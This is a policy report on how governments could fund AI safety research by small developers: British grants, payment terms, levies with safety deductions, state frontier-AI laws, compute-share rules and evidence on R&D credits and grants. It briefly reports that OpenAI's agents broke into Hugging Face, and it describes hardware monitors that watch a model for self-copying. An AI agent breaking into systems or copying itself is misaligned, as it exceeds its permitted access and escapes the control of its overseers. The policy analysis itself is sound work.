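The grants have produced little public evidence so far. In August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed no findings from the funded projects. This is unsurprising because AISI recommends projects of six months to two years, and a two-year project that began when AISI announced the awards would end in early 2028. The number of applications shows that researchers want the money, but not that it makes AI safer.

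The programme has also been hard to plan around. In February 2026 AISI promised to open a second round that summer. By August it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that missed the six-week window in 2025 has not been able to apply since, and a start-up may not be eligible for the academic grants.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch. It is unclear whether any US federal agency has since opened such a programme. The Genesis Mission is much larger, but it is not aimed at safety research.

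Even the British programme is small relative to the problem it addresses. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) estimated that the whole world, companies included, spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $35 million, is 9% of $400 million, and it will be spent over up to two years. Fox proposed a government-backed Global Alignment Fund and calculated that global spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries with AI safety institutes each added 1% of public research spending. His estimates are rough and predate the Alignment Project, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if they were far off.

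### When a $200,000 grant gets paid

Take a project that costs $20,000 a month for ten months, starting in January. A funder could pay the whole $200,000 in advance, and the recipient would need no cash of its own.

DSIT instead pays monthly in arrears. The recipient covers January's costs and submits its claim by the tenth working day of February. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. If approval takes two weeks, the money for January arrives at the end of March, by which time the recipient has spent $60,000. The recipient has to cover that much again every month, because each payment covers one month's costs while another month's bills come in. The final payment arrives at the end of December, two months after the work ends.

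If the funder pays only for results, the recipient has to finance the whole project. The table assumes that the recipient borrows at 15% a year and that payment for results also comes two months after the project ends.

| | In advance | Monthly in arrears | On results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the recipient needs | None | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Interest on borrowing it | None | $6,250 | $17,500 |
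| Funder's loss if the recipient takes the first payment and does no work | Up to $200,000 | Nothing, if it checks claims properly | Nothing |
| Who pays if the team works well but the idea fails | Funder | Funder | Recipient |

Payment on results also has to exceed the cost of the research to attract applicants. If a $200,000 project has a 50% chance of success, the funder must offer $400,000 for the recipient to break even on average, before interest, and the recipient would still lose $200,000 half the time. A large laboratory can spread that risk over many projects, but a small one may close after the first failure.

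Another reason for the funder to carry the risk of failure is that negative results can be useful. Fox points out that if a serious effort to solve alignment produced nothing, governments would learn something important about how to handle AI. A contract that pays only for success gives researchers no reason to document a failed approach carefully. The funder could avoid this by paying for a completed experiment whatever the result.

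AISI's Challenge Fund originally paid when a project was complete. Three months after the launch, in response to applicants' comments, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears to help smaller organisations. On the assumptions above, that cuts the cash a recipient needs by 70%, to $60,000, which is still too much for a laboratory with no reserves.

If the funder paid $60,000 at the start and then paid the first seven monthly claims as usual, the recipient could finish the project without using its own cash. The funder would lose at most $60,000 if the recipient stopped work. AISI already allows one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances. Making an advance payment standard for small recipients would cost the government little, since it would pay the same total a few months earlier.

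Cloud credits also help because the recipient doesn't have to pay the compute bill first. If credits covered half the project, the recipient would need $30,000 instead of $60,000.

### Which conditions can a small group meet?

The conditions on the research itself are fairly light. The recipient owns the intellectual property it creates, but gives the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Like the duty to publish in the tax-credit proposal, the licence is a small burden for a nonprofit but could expose a start-up's methods to competitors.

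AISI sets publication restrictions case by case. Government funders generally apply standard reporting rules, while private investors may want to keep commercial details secret. Teams that need dedicated hardware for security reasons can ask for it, which matters to small groups that study dangerous capabilities but could not afford a secure cluster.

The sponsor usually holds a monthly call with the team, and AISI doesn't require laboratory visits. DSIT's auditors can ask to see records, premises and staff. A small group can manage this, but most small groups couldn't meet a requirement to let outside evaluators test their advanced models, because they don't have any. They need access to other companies' models, and the Alignment Project can help with credits for using them.

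The financial conditions are harder to meet. DSIT requires audited accounts or an auditor's certificate within six months of the end of the recipient's financial year. Universities already have their accounts audited, but a new laboratory may have to hire an auditor for the first time. It can use the grant to pay for certifying how it spent the money. AISI also lets recipients claim overheads at 20% of labour costs without detailed calculations, which saves a small office a lot of paperwork.

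The recipient also bears the risk of overruns. AISI covers all eligible costs but doesn't allow a contingency reserve, so if a $200,000 project runs 10% over budget, the laboratory must find the extra $20,000 or ask for more. A foreign laboratory also bears currency risk. If DSIT has agreed a grant in pounds worth $200,000 and the pound falls 5% against the dollar, an American recipient loses about $10,000.

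DSIT can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. A laboratory that owes its researchers three months' notice would have to pay them for the remaining weeks from its own funds. AISI says the terms are not negotiable. A university can usually move staff to another project, while a small laboratory might have to use short contracts and would then struggle to recruit experienced people.

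### Would companies do the work anyway?

Some people in the AI safety field argue that grants often pay for research that AI companies would soon do themselves. Companies want models that follow instructions and resist misuse because failures drive customers away. That incentive grew in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A grant for detecting misbehaving agents may now produce a result only a few months before companies would have reached it themselves.

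Suppose a grant funds a $200,000 project, and there is a 70% chance that a company would have produced and shared the same result anyway. The grant then adds a new result only 30% of the time, so each additional result costs about $667,000. That figure ignores the benefit of getting the other results earlier, which could be large if AI is advancing quickly.

The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but a nonprofit can truthfully say that it would not do a project without the grant even if OpenAI is about to do the same research. The selection panel therefore also has to consider what AI companies are likely to do. It can only guess, because companies keep many of their plans secret.

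Another reply to this criticism is that a company may keep a safety method secret, whereas a public grant can pay for one that everybody can use. Independent researchers can also test a company's claims with no product to protect. When it joined the Alignment Project, OpenAI argued that independent teams complement its internal work. This is some evidence of their value, though OpenAI is hardly neutral. Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could steer its share of the money towards research that helps its products.

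The funded projects probably differ in how much they add. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. A company under pressure to release its next model is unlikely to pay for this work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that judges the reliability of information and has as little drive as possible to act on its own. This system differs from the agents that large companies sell.

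A third project is closer to AI companies' own interests. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method with a more predictable outcome, to steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. The public money adds most if they still pursue the safety work once the commercial benefits become clear.

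A more radical argument is that safety work can be wasted even when no company would have done it. If researchers prevent small, visible failures, companies and governments may worry less and do less about safety themselves. On this view, funders should prefer work that does little to hide the warning signs, such as ambitious new approaches to alignment or methods for checking compliance with international treaties. But nobody has measured how strongly companies and governments respond to such failures, and the public would have to accept real accidents now in the hope of better policy later. The argument supports funding some unusual projects, but it is a poor reason to refuse a grant for preventing a known harm.

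### Reputation, persuasion and fixed tests

The other main criticism is that grant committees reward famous researchers and people who write good applications. Researchers know much more about what they will do than the funder does, so an applicant can relabel ordinary AI development as safety work. The problem gets worse as more money enters the field.

The Alignment Project's selection process gives this criticism some support. AISI invited people who were only beginning to explore alignment, but said applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win. The three projects described above, which AISI chose to illustrate its awards, all involve well-known scientists. The first stage, for which AISI's timetable allowed only a week, removed about 700 of the 800 applicants based on short statements and publication lists. The full assessment removed 41 more.

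AISI's safeguards include an independent panel, which limits favouritism, and help from the sponsor for shortlisted teams to improve their proposals, which should reduce the advantage of polished writing. But teams rejected before the shortlist get neither this help nor individual feedback. Past work is also useful evidence, because a team that has finished several difficult projects is more likely to finish another, and a funder that ignored this would waste money. Several of the winners were already known for work in economics or physics, so the programme has at least brought new people into safety research.

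One proposal would replace part of the funder's judgement with fixed tests. A third party would hold the grant in escrow until the recipient met set conditions. Sensors on the processors would show how much computing the laboratory used and where. A program running in a sealed part of the hardware would monitor the AI model for forbidden actions, such as copying itself, without revealing the laboratory's secrets. If the records didn't match or the model took a forbidden action, the system would automatically stop payment.

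Such tests would suit a large laboratory with its own data centre better than a small group. A start-up that rents compute cannot install sensors on its provider's machines, and a team of economists barely uses processors. The tests would also show only that a laboratory had followed the rules. A useless experiment could pass them as easily as a good one, so somebody would still have to choose which research to fund.

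Automatic stops could be dangerous for a laboratory without reserves. If a monthly check wrongly failed an honest recipient 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a ten-month project would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A small laboratory already waiting for $60,000 might be unable to pay its staff while it appealed. The funder could have a person review each failure before withholding payment, but that would bring back some of the discretion the tests were meant to remove.

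Simpler tests would be more practical. A funder could release an instalment when the team's code runs on a clean machine and reproduces the reported result, or when the team publishes a dataset of the agreed size. It could also hide applicants' names in the first round and look at their track records only after judging the ideas. Expert reviewers would still decide whether an idea was worth funding, and the funder would use the fixed tests to determine whether the team had delivered what it promised.

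## How does tying support to existing obligations compare?

A grant programme needs new public money and a panel to decide who gets it. A government can avoid both by letting developers deduct support from something they already owe, such as a tax, levy, fee or legal duty. The payroll tax offset already works this way. The drawback is a ceiling, because nobody can deduct more than they owe:

benefit = the smaller of the support offered and the sum owed

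A developer that owes nothing receives nothing, however useful its work is.

### A levy with a safety deduction

Imagine that a government charges AI developers a yearly levy of 1% on revenue above $500 million. A laboratory with $10 billion of revenue would owe:

1% × ($10,000,000,000 − $500,000,000) = $95,000,000

Now let every developer subtract 25% of its safety spending from its levy, the same rate as in the tax-credit examples.

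| Developer | Revenue | Safety spending | Support offered | Levy owed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $300,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Nonprofit laboratory | No sales | $1 million | $250,000 | $0 | $0 |
| New laboratory that has raised $2 billion | No sales | $100 million | $25 million | $0 | $0 |
| Large laboratory | $10 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $95 million | $50 million |
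| Large laboratory that spends more on safety | $10 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | $95 million | $95 million |

Unlike a non-refundable credit against profit tax, the deduction helps a large laboratory even when it makes a loss, because the levy depends on revenue. Even a carryforward would be worthless to the start-up and the nonprofit, since neither is likely ever to have $500 million of revenue. The new laboratory also gets nothing, although it is rich and may be training a powerful model.

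The ceiling also weakens the incentive for the biggest spenders. At a rate of 25%, $380 million of safety spending cancels the whole $95 million levy, and spending beyond that earns the laboratory nothing. A laboratory that already spends $1 billion on safety would stop paying the levy without doing any new work.

The effect on taxpayers and the start-up depends on whether the levy is new. If it is, the laboratory deducts $50 million but still pays $45 million more than before, and the start-up is no worse off against it than without the policy. But if the government lets the laboratory deduct the $50 million from a tax it was already paying, taxpayers lose $50 million and the start-up has to compete for staff and processors with a richer rival.

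### What small developers owe under AI laws

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table draws on the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

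| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | The same, within 72 hours | The same, within 72 hours |
| Extra duties of large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
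| Payment to the regulator | None | A share of the regulator's costs, from large developers only | A share of the regulator's costs, from large developers only |

The start-up from the earlier examples has no obligations under any of these laws. Its $800,000 compute bill covers about 164,000 hours on a B200 processor. If each processor performs 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that comes to less than 5 × 10²³ operations a year, about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 35 million hours and cost $170 million at the same price.

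Building on another developer's frontier model does not bring a small company under these laws either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning counts towards a model's total compute, but the California and New York definitions depend on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that adapts a downloaded model should therefore fall outside both laws. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

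A developer with little revenue can have few obligations under these laws, even if it is large in other ways. A new laboratory that has raised $2 billion, trained a frontier model and sold nothing must publish reports and disclose incidents, but it pays no fee and is not subject to New York's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. Before its 2026 amendment, New York's law used compute to decide which developers were large. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. This made the three laws more consistent but left revenue as the only measure of size.

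These thresholds may change. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require further laws. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Many duties in the EU AI Act depend on what a system is for, not on the developer's revenue, so they also apply to small firms. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants has to document and test it, much as a large company would. The Act eases the burden by giving small firms free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Small firms can also use a simpler form of technical documentation, and they pay lower fees when an outside body has to check their system. For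 most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A start-up with €1 million of turnover therefore risks at most €30,000 for such a breach.

This relief helps companies that have a product to certify, but the savings are small. A start-up that pays half the price of a €20,000 outside check saves €10,000. The Act does not cover AI systems and models that exist only for scientific research, so most nonprofit laboratories and university groups have no such fees to reduce.

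### Other obligations that could carry support

A government could require each laboratory to spend a minimum share of its compute or research budget on safety, instead of charging a levy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites several versions of this idea. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI voluntarily promised a fifth of its compute to safety.

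A rule like this could help small developers if laboratories could meet part of it by paying outsiders. Under the one-third rule, a laboratory with a $4 billion research budget would owe $1.33 billion of safety work. If it had to spend 1% of that outside the company, independent groups would receive about $13 million. The government would need to value donated compute at the laboratory's own cost, because otherwise a laboratory could meet its obligation with overpriced credits.

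Without a size threshold, the same rule would require the start-up to spend a third of its $2 million budget, or $667,000, on safety even if its product carried no serious risk. A nonprofit safety laboratory would already comply.

Minimum shares are also hard to enforce. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from work on more powerful models.

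**Refundable deposits.** Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if their model had caused no safety problems. The idea is based on deposits for drinks bottles. In Michigan, people returned 95% of bottles after the first year of the scheme. But a model's safety is harder to check than a bottle's return, because a model that has caused no known harm in three years may still be dangerous or may have had few users.

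A deposit is also harder on a small developer than on a large one. Take a deposit of $1 million that the government holds for three years at 4% interest. A start-up that pays 15% a year for its money loses the equivalent of $260,000 today:

$1,000,000 − $1,000,000 × (1.04 ÷ 1.15)³ ≈ $260,000

A large laboratory that pays 8% loses about $107,000. Bornstein and Bedi also mention, as an alternative, a loan for developing the model. That would suit the start-up better, because the cash would come at the beginning.

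Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers is limited in much the same way as the levy. The government can recover only benefits that a developer has used, so one with years of losses and unused credits might have almost nothing to give back.

**Taxes on processors.** Jones's suggested tax on processors would reach every user of AI compute, but small developers could not deduct their safety spending from it, because the data-centre owner would owe the tax. The owner would try to recover it through higher rents. A 5% tax on a $40,000 processor is $2,000, or about 8 cents for each hour of use if the processor works 70% of the time for four years. If the owner passed all of it on, the start-up's 164,000 hours would cost $13,000 more.

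Bornstein and Bedi's main proposal, tradable permits, can pay small companies that have no tax bill. The government gives AI companies allowances, and a company that uses less than its allowance can sell the rest. How much a small company gains depends on how the government allocates the allowances. If it bases them on past use, a new company gets none. If it bases them on output, a start-up that produces each answer with 40% less computing than the official benchmark can sell 40% of its allowance. The scheme rewards efficient computing, not safety. A nonprofit that publishes research and serves no users would have no output on which to base an allowance.

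### The case for tying, and its limits

The best argument for tying support to existing obligations is that it costs the government less. In the levy example, the government gives the large laboratory a $50 million reduction and still collects $45 million. Without a levy, a refundable credit for the same safety work would cost the government $50 million. Legislators who would not vote to pay a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept a levy that the company can reduce by doing safety work.

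Tying support to existing obligations also puts the burden mainly on developers whose systems could do the most damage. The states' thresholds apply to companies that train very large models and sell them widely. A start-up that makes testing tools is much less likely to cause a catastrophe, so exempting it makes sense. But revenue is a rough measure of danger. Under a 1% levy, a cautious laboratory with $20 billion of sales would owe more than twice as much as a reckless one with $9 billion, and a secretive laboratory with no sales would owe nothing. A levy on training compute would cover the secretive laboratory, though compute would be harder to check than revenue.

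A tied deduction would be fairly simple to administer, since large developers already report revenue on their tax returns, and New York and Illinois will require them to file disclosure statements. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit of each large developer's compliance with the state's safety law. The legislature could ask the same auditor to check claims of safety spending, which would cost less than sending a separate inspector. Like the payroll offset, a tied deduction is hard to exploit with a fake company.

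Some obligations are bad candidates for a deduction, such as the fees in New York and Illinois, which pay for the office that enforces the law. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six large developers share the bill equally. Each owes $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion. If they could all deduct their safety research from the fee, the office would lose its budget and the developers would barely benefit.

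Waiving a duty can be worse than waiving a fee. If a government excused a laboratory from its annual audit in return for more safety research, it would have less evidence that the research was any good. Start-ups and nonprofits that acquire the necessary skills could also earn fees by auditing large laboratories. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no formal auditing experience. Auditors would have to be financially independent of the laboratories, which may be difficult for groups that take their donations.

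Tying support to existing obligations does not directly help most small developers, whatever the rate. To support them, a government has to spend some of the money that large developers pay.

### Large developers pay and small ones receive

The simplest way to combine the two is to make part of the levy non-deductible and use it for grants. Suppose that the laboratory can cancel up to four-fifths of its $95 million through safety spending but must always pay the remaining fifth:

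$95,000,000 × 20% = $19,000,000

That would fund 95 grants of $200,000 every year with money from a single laboratory. If running the programme took a tenth of the money, the rest would fund 85. For comparison, Britain's Alignment Project has funded 60 projects from its £27 million.

Unlike the revenue from the surcharges that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed, the fixed fifth of the levy would not shrink as large laboratories did more safety work. The fund would still rise and fall with the industry's revenue. If the laboratory's sales halved to $5 billion, its levy would fall to $45 million and the grants to $9 million. A reserve equal to one year's grants would let the government keep its promises to existing recipients.

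The government could also start paying grants before the work begins, using money from the previous year's levy. Recipients would then avoid the borrowing they may need when a government pays in arrears, as Britain's does.

Large laboratories would probably pass some of the levy on to their customers. The levy in the example is 0.95% of revenue, so a start-up that spends $100,000 a year on access to the laboratory's model would pay at most about $950 more. A $200,000 grant would far exceed that increase, but not every developer would win one.

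The states' existing charges could not pay for such a fund. New York's law limits its charge to the cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend the charge to cover grants, and the same department could collect it from the same payers. An independent body would have to choose the recipients, so the laboratories could not steer the money away from their critics.

### Lessons from the UK apprenticeship levy

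Britain has used a similar arrangement for training since 2017. Its apprenticeship levy is 0.5% of an employer's annual wage bill, minus an allowance of £15,000, so only employers with wage bills above £3 million pay it. An employer with a wage bill of £10 million owes £35,000 a year, while the start-up, with about £1.2 million, would owe nothing.

In England, the levy goes into an online account that the employer can spend on training and assessing apprentices. Small employers have no levy to spend, so the government pays at least 95% of their training costs directly. A large employer can also transfer up to half of its yearly funds to other businesses, such as its suppliers. The scheme therefore uses the combined design, giving levy payers a deduction and other employers a grant.

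Unspent money in an employer's account expires. The limit was 24 months for most of the levy's history, and the government has announced a cut to 12. Employers have let billions of pounds expire since 2019. The government relied on much of that money to pay for apprentices at small firms. But the levy raises more than the government spends on apprenticeships. In 2024–25 it brought in roughly £4 billion, while England's apprenticeship budget was under £3 billion. Part of the difference went to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Treasury kept the rest.

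An AI levy could fail in the same way. If small developers received only what large laboratories failed to claim, their grants would shrink whenever the laboratories claimed more. A finance ministry could also spend the money on something else if the law did not reserve it. Both are reasons to set the fifth aside in law.

Critics of the apprenticeship levy also complain that employers have used it to relabel training they already provided, including management courses for experienced staff. A laboratory with $95 million at stake would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. The problem would be worse in AI because safety research has no equivalent of the published standard that the British government approves for each apprenticeship.

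### Which compute should a laboratory give up?

A levy raises money, but a minimum share of compute takes processors away from other uses. Gan's model compares taking them from serving customers with taking them from making models more powerful, which he calls capability research.

The model follows one laboratory through 18 months of very rapid progress. At the start, AI can automate coding, and by the end it outperforms top human experts. The laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Without any change, the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI is 75%. Gan takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, where it is a judgement about one imagined future rather than an estimate from data. A regulator then tries to reduce the risk under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services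 they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months.

Taking the compute from customers leaves progress on schedule, but they get less service in the meantime. Halving capability research's share instead slows progress, delaying the end of the period by 4.1 months. The delay is fairly short because research speed rises only with the square root of compute and the total supply keeps growing.

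Slower progress gives researchers longer to learn before each more powerful model arrives, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer to the models it already has. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, so moving a small amount of compute to safety reduces risk by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. The result reverses if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes.

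The slower route also costs customers something, because better models reach them later. When capability research ends, it also frees a lot of compute, and a delay postpones that too. Gan therefore compares how much risk each source removes for a given loss of service. The answer depends on what happens to the freed compute:

| After the period ends | Customers' share of compute | Risk removed by cutting capability research, compared with cutting customer services | Cheaper source |
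|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 95% | About a quarter less | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 45% | About a third more | Capability research |

The two sources are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. The best steady policy that takes compute only from customers raises safety's share from 5% to 14.8% and cuts customers' share from 45% to 35.2%. Doing more of the safety work early improves on this, because the knowledge then protects against more of the later danger. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

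These results give only weak support for taking compute from customers. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In his model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute once it uses more than 64% of the total, even if customers could use all the compute it later frees. Anthropic's 73% includes safety work and other internal uses as well as capability research, but it suggests that the model's main case may have the wrong starting point. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the shares.

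The model does not include small developers. It has one laboratory, which does all the safety research, a single group of customers, and no prices. In practice, the customers include start-ups that build on the laboratory's AI model and nonprofits that study it. Cutting customers' share of computing from 45% to 35.2% removes 22% of the computing available to them at any given time. If the laboratory protected its largest contracts, small customers, including some that use the service for safety work, would lose more than that.

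A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the laboratory count compute it gives to independent safety researchers towards its minimum share. Gan's policy moves almost 10% of the laboratory's compute into safety. If these researchers received a twentieth of that, or about 0.5% of the total, a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on compute would give them about $24 million worth a year, 30 times the start-up's annual compute bill.

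## Do credits or grants do more for small firms?

Any subsidy achieves little if it has low additionality, the economists' term for the share of subsidised work that would not have happened without it. The best studies of ordinary research subsidies find that small firms short of cash respond strongly to both credits and grants. But none compares a credit with a grant of equal value for the same firms, so they don't show which does more.

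### Why winners are hard to compare with everyone else

Comparing firms that win grants with firms that don't can overstate the effect of the grants, because firms apply when they have a promising project and officials choose the most promising applicants. Suppose 100 firms win grants and raise their research spending by 40% over three years, while 100 firms of the same size and sector without grants raise theirs by 10%. If the winners would have raised their spending by 35% anyway, the grants account for only 5 points of the 30-point difference. A Swedish working paper, *The long-term effects of R&D subsidies on firm performance* (2022), warns that matching firms by turnover or sector may not remove this bias, because winners can also differ in ways the data do not record.

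Funding rules sometimes create a better comparison by accident. If officials rank 30 applicants and can fund ten, the first and thirtieth probably differ a great deal, but the tenth and eleventh may be almost equally good, and only the tenth gets the money. Researchers collect many such close cases and measure how much results jump at the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. It also works with size limits, such as a rule that gives firms with fewer than 50 employees a higher rate.

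The method fails if firms can choose whether to be above or below the size limit. A company that stays at 49 employees to keep a higher rate may differ from one that grows to 51, so researchers check whether firms bunch just below the limit.

Even a sound result applies only to applicants near the cut-off. It does not show what a grant did for the top applicant, which might have found investors anyway, or what one would have done for the applicant ranked thirtieth. The result can also overstate the total benefit. If a winner uses its grant to hire a researcher away from a loser, the gap between them grows by two researchers, but the country has no more researchers than before.

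### Tax credits in Canada and Britain

Canada's refundable credit is close to what many small AI developers would want. In *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020) studied a 2004 change that let some private companies claim the credit at 35% instead of 20% on more of their research. These companies then raised their research spending by an average of 17% relative to companies the change did not affect. They estimate that a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research raises spending by about 1.5%.

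The companies that gained from the change had taxable incomes of roughly C$200,000 to C$500,000 in the previous year. They were small but profitable, so the result does not directly measure how a start-up without profits would respond.

An elasticity can be converted into research per dollar of subsidy. If a firm spends $1 million on research and receives a new credit for 10% of the cost, an elasticity of 1.5 means it raises its spending to $1.15 million. The government pays 10% of that, or $115,000, and gets $150,000 of additional research, which is about $1.30 per dollar of subsidy.

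| Elasticity | Additional research | Cost to the government | Additional research per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50,000 | $105,000 | $0.48 |
| 1.5 | $150,000 | $115,000 | $1.30 |
| 2.6 | $260,000 | $126,000 | $2.06 |

Above $1, the firm adds money of its own. Below $1, part of the subsidy replaces money the firm would have spent anyway.

The highest figure comes from Britain, which in 2008 raised the asset ceiling for its more generous research relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared firms just below the new ceiling with firms just above it. An early version, published in 2016, put the elasticity at about 2.6 and found no sign that firms had manipulated their assets to qualify. The 2020 version estimated that £1 of tax relief produced about £2 of private research, and that British business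 research would have been about 13% lower without the relief.

Spending alone could be a misleading measure because, as the American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) notes, companies may relabel existing projects or add poor ones to claim the relief. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore also counted patents, adjusted for quality. Patenting rose, and the effect lasted up to seven years. Firms working on similar technologies also became more innovative, which is the kind of spillover that justifies a research subsidy.

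The British study shows that a research credit can work well for medium-sized firms. Firms short of finance drove the result, which gives a reason to expect a credit to work for smaller firms too. But a firm near the ceiling had about €86 million in assets, while the start-up in this report's examples spends $2 million a year.

*Tax Incentives for Research and Development* (Rao and Simcoe, 2026) reports increasing evidence that small firms respond more to tax incentives than large ones, though estimates of the response vary widely between countries, periods and types of firm.

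A firm's age may matter more than its size. *The bang for the buck* (2025) uses an economic model and data on listed companies to estimate which firms' research incentives do most for economic growth. Support for young firms does the most per dollar, and support for firms that are merely small does less. A 20-year-old software consultancy and a new AI laboratory may both have ten employees, but on this evidence the laboratory is the better target. The evidence is weaker for start-ups, because a young listed company has already solved much of its financing problem.

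These credit studies do not separate the effect of making a credit refundable from the effect of raising its rate. Coughter, summarising research on American credits, reports that refunds would increase the credit's value most for small, young firms. That value is easier to calculate than how much more research the firms would do.

### Grants in America and Europe

The US Department of Energy awards research grants to small businesses in two phases. Phase 1 pays about $150,000 for early work on an idea, and Phase 2 pays about $1 million to develop it. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared applicants just above and below the cut-off in the department's rankings. Her later report for the department (Howell 2019) describes data from 1995 to 2013 on programmes for renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels.

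A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft of the study. If 100 firms each receive $150,000, the government spends $15 million and nine more firms raise venture capital than would have without the awards, at a cost of about $1.7 million per additional firm. The awards also increased patenting, revenue and survival, so venture capital is only part of the return.

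In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that the larger Phase 2 awards had no measurable effect except for a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2, and she found signs that the weaker firms were more likely to apply. These results suggest that a programme with $1 million to spend should consider six early awards before one large one, though a different group of applicants might have used the larger awards better.

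Howell argues that the grants helped firms because they used the money to build and test prototypes. Investors may also take a grant as a sign that experts think the firm is good, but Howell thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason the grants helped. If it were, a government could save money by giving firms certificates instead.

Under the EU's SME Instrument for small and medium-sized businesses, independent experts ranked the applicants, and the EU funded as many as the budget allowed. Applicants who were good enough to fund but missed out because the money had run out received a "Seal of Excellence" instead. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues found in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* that the seal alone did not improve a firm's performance. A government should therefore not expect much from giving safety start-ups a quality label without money.

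In VoxEU, Santoleri and colleagues describe their study of every competition from 2014 to 2017. The awards were €50,000 for a feasibility study and €0.5 million to €2.5 million for research and development. Grants increased investment, employment, survival and the chance of raising private equity, but the estimated gain in revenue was less certain. The effects were larger for younger and smaller firms and in countries where credit was harder to get, according to the Public Policy Institute (2025).

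Howell and Brown, in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, linked grant applicants to American tax records and found that winning a grant raised average pay. The gains went to employees who had joined the firm before the award, and were larger for those who had been there longer. This may help a small laboratory keep researchers whom a large one would like to hire, but it also means that a $200,000 grant may buy less than $200,000 of additional research.

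### What happens when a firm gets both?

A grant usually reduces the spending on which a firm can claim a credit, as with Canada's compute fund, so a firm that wins a grant gets a smaller credit. Suppose the start-up could claim a 25% refundable credit, worth $500,000, on its whole $2 million budget. If it then won an $800,000 grant for its compute, it could claim only for its $1.2 million of salaries, and the credit would fall to $300,000. The grant would leave it only $600,000 better off.

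But the grant might also let the start-up do work it could not otherwise begin. If it used the money this freed to hire four more researchers at $150,000 each, it could claim another $150,000 of credit, and much of the loss would disappear. In general:

value of one more dollar of grant = $1 + change in the credit

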